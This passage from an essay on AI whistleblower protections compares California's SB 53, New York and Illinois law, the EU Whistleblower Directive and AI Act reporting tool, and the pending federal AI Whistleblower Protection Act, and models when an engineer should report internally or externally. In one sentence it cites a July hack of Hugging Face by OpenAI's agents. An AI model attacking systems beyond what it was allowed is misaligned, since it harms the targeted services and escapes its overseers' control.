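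From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals on the reports received from covered employees. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The attorney general's first report may show whether anyone uses the state's channel. It would be far more useful if it also counted how many of these employees had first reported internally, and how many of those had received their monthly updates. The law doesn't require either figure, but its wording allows both. If only three or four employees report, the attorney general might have to withhold some details to protect them.

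California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by the same date, whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. If the state lowered the computing threshold, the duty to provide updates could apply to more companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law on advanced AI, unlike Illinois's, has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general employment law protects some engineers better than California's does. According to LawAI, New York's employment law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of serious danger even when only one person is at risk. A contractor in New York who thinks a launch is reckless may therefore have protection that she would lack in California.

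New York generally expects her to tell the company first. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects a report to a public body only if the employee has made a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step in several situations, such as when she reasonably believes that:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
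- telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence;
- the supervisor already knows and will not act.

An unanswered internal report has legal value in New York because it helps show that the employer had a chance to correct the problem. A dated acknowledgement is good evidence of when that chance began.

Since 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if no one broke a law. From January 2027, an engineer there will also have a right to monthly updates. Nobody yet knows how strictly the state will enforce that right.

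### The route through European authorities

The EU Whistleblower Directive lets an engineer report directly to a public authority, whether or not she has told her company. Member states must encourage people to use internal channels first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation.

The rules for going public are stricter, and an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself. Under Article 15, a whistleblower normally has to report to an authority first, then wait to see whether appropriate action follows within the time allowed for feedback. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may put the public in imminent or obvious danger. The same applies if she reasonably believes that going to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because the authority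 may be colluding with the company.

Suppose an engineer in Dublin tells her company, waits for the full feedback period and then goes to an authority. Under the directive's deadlines, she would wait about six and a half months before she could tell a journalist under the normal rule, or nine and a half if the authority used its longer limit. Going straight to the authority would cut this to a little over three months, or six. If the public is already using the model, even three months is too long. If she goes to a journalist sooner, her protection may depend on whether a court agrees that she had reasonable grounds to believe the danger was imminent.

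The directive has the same weakness as SB 53 when a company fails to answer. Article 23 requires penalties for hindering reports, retaliating against reporters, bringing vexatious lawsuits against them and revealing their identity. It does not require a penalty for failing to give feedback, although a member state can add its own fine.

The directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The delays that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's rules for high-risk systems and did not change that date. Also in November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool. Staff can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox.

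The Commission can do more about a dangerous model than California's attorney general can. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to evaluate them for serious risks, so the missing test might itself breach the Act. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool too, but she cannot rely on European law to protect her job.

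The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The chapter lists signs of such a culture, including that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and that the company acts on reports appropriately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code sets no deadline for replying to a reporter, and a company doesn't have to show every sign on the list. But the AI Office could ask a signatory how it knows that it acts on reports, and a company that kept no record of its replies to reporters would find that hard to answer.

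### The federal bill on failing to respond

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a bill pending in the U.S. Senate, would treat an inadequate response as a kind of wrongdoing. It defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law related to AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, unlike SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

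The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report such a failure to a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated, the engineer could complain to the Labor Department, and sue in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. She could get her job back, along with twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. The company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights, or require her to go through arbitration first.

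The company would not be fined for the inadequate response itself, because the bill penalises only retaliation. "Respond" also means responding to the danger, and does not give the reporter a right to an answer. A company that fixed the model would have responded even if it never wrote to the engineer, but excellent monthly updates to her might not count as a response if the model stayed unchanged.

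The definition may also leave out an employee's first warning. Suppose the engineer discovers that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen and tells her manager. Nobody has failed to respond yet, because nobody else knew about the danger. Under a literal reading, the bill might protect her only if she later complains that the manager ignored her. Sayidali and colleagues interpret the bill as protecting people who disclose the danger itself, and a court might well agree, since the literal reading would discourage the most useful report. Congress could remove the doubt by adding such dangers to the definition.

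Sayidali and colleagues use the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to illustrate the gap the bill could fill. They argue that if an employee had foreseen the hack and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The main federal whistleblower statute already uses the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, but it protects only government employees.

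An employee who relied on the bill would also have to complain to the Labor Department before going to court, possibly within 90 days. The bill borrows its complaint procedures from an aviation safety law with that deadline, so unless Congress specifies a longer period, someone who waited a year could lose her claim. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year limit, which applies to going to court, and a second limit of three years runs from when she learned the key facts.

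The bill has support but has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups later endorsed it in a letter to the chair of the responsible committee, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure is fast, but a single senator can block it, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending in early November.

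There is little time left to pass the bill, because the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills that have not passed by then expire, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. At the start of December, lawmakers were still discussing what to add to the defence bill.

### Whether federal law could remove the update duty

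Another federal bill could weaken existing state rules. The FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models publish safety information, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

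The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have set penalties of up to $1 million a day and, for three years, overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

If Congress passed something similar, the engineer might keep her protection from retaliation but lose her monthly update. California's general whistleblower law applies to every employer and doesn't regulate model development, so it would probably remain in force. The update duty applies only to large frontier developers and is part of a law about their models, so a company could more easily argue that federal law overrides it. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

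*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only less stringent state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Much would then depend on how courts compare the laws. For example, the federal law might require stricter audits than California's but not require developers to update people who report concerns. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, California's update requirement would survive. If it compared them as a whole, it might decide that California's law was less stringent and that the federal law overrides all of it. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that state rules on internal reporting remain in force.

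### Reporting internally first or getting advice first

Companies ask staff to raise concerns internally, while some whistleblower advocates tell them to see a lawyer or report outside the company first. Seeing a lawyer is a separate decision from reporting outside, and it doesn't warn the company or commit the engineer to anything. The lawyer can tell her whether she is probably a covered employee, which documents she may keep and whether she should go to the Securities and Exchange Commission first.

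The main drawback of seeing a lawyer first is delay. If a released model may be dangerous and the company could run the missing test tomorrow, a week spent looking for a lawyer could matter. The engineer could ask her manager about the test now and see a lawyer the same week. If she intends to accuse the director of hiding a bad result, she should get legal advice first, because she can't take the accusation back.

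The harder decision is whether to tell the company about the problem before telling a regulator. In the earlier model, an internal report initially had a 0.45 chance of producing a fix, and an outside report had a 0.6 chance. If an employee reports internally, waits two weeks and goes outside only if nothing happens, the combined chance is 0.45 + (0.55 × 0.6), or 0.78. This assumes the company's refusal doesn't make the regulator less likely to succeed.

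An internal report might make a later outside report less likely to produce a fix, because it gives the company time to tidy its records. Let *q* be the chance that the outside report produces a fix after such a warning. Reporting internally first is still more likely to fix the problem if 0.45 + 0.55*q* exceeds 0.6, which requires *q* to be above about 0.27. Going outside first is therefore the better choice only if the warning cuts the regulator's chance of producing a fix by more than half.

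The answer changes if she has little faith that the company will fix the problem. If a known refusal lowered her estimate of the chance of an internal fix to 0.23, *q* would have to exceed 0.48 for reporting internally first to remain the better choice, so a modest loss of evidence would be enough to favour going outside first. The calculation also leaves out retaliation. Reporting twice can expose her to it twice, though a record of the internal report may help her in court.

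Staff at OpenAI have some reason to think the company is unlikely to act on an internal warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Those warnings resemble the engineer's. But outsiders rarely hear about warnings that led to a quick fix, so this report can't show how often OpenAI acts on them.

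An internal report about the missing test is probably the better first step if she trusts someone in the channel, because the company can run the test within days and a regulator probably can't. She should report outside the company first if the people she would accuse control the investigation, if they are likely to destroy evidence, or if the company already knows about a serious danger and has refused to act. New York's exceptions are similar and are a sensible guide even for someone who works elsewhere.

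If she reports internally first, she should decide before sending the report when she will report outside the company, because it is easy to keep giving a silent employer another week. Two weeks is generous for a model that the public is already using. If by then the company has neither run the test nor convincingly explained why it doesn't need to, she can call the attorney general's hotline and give the date of her first report.
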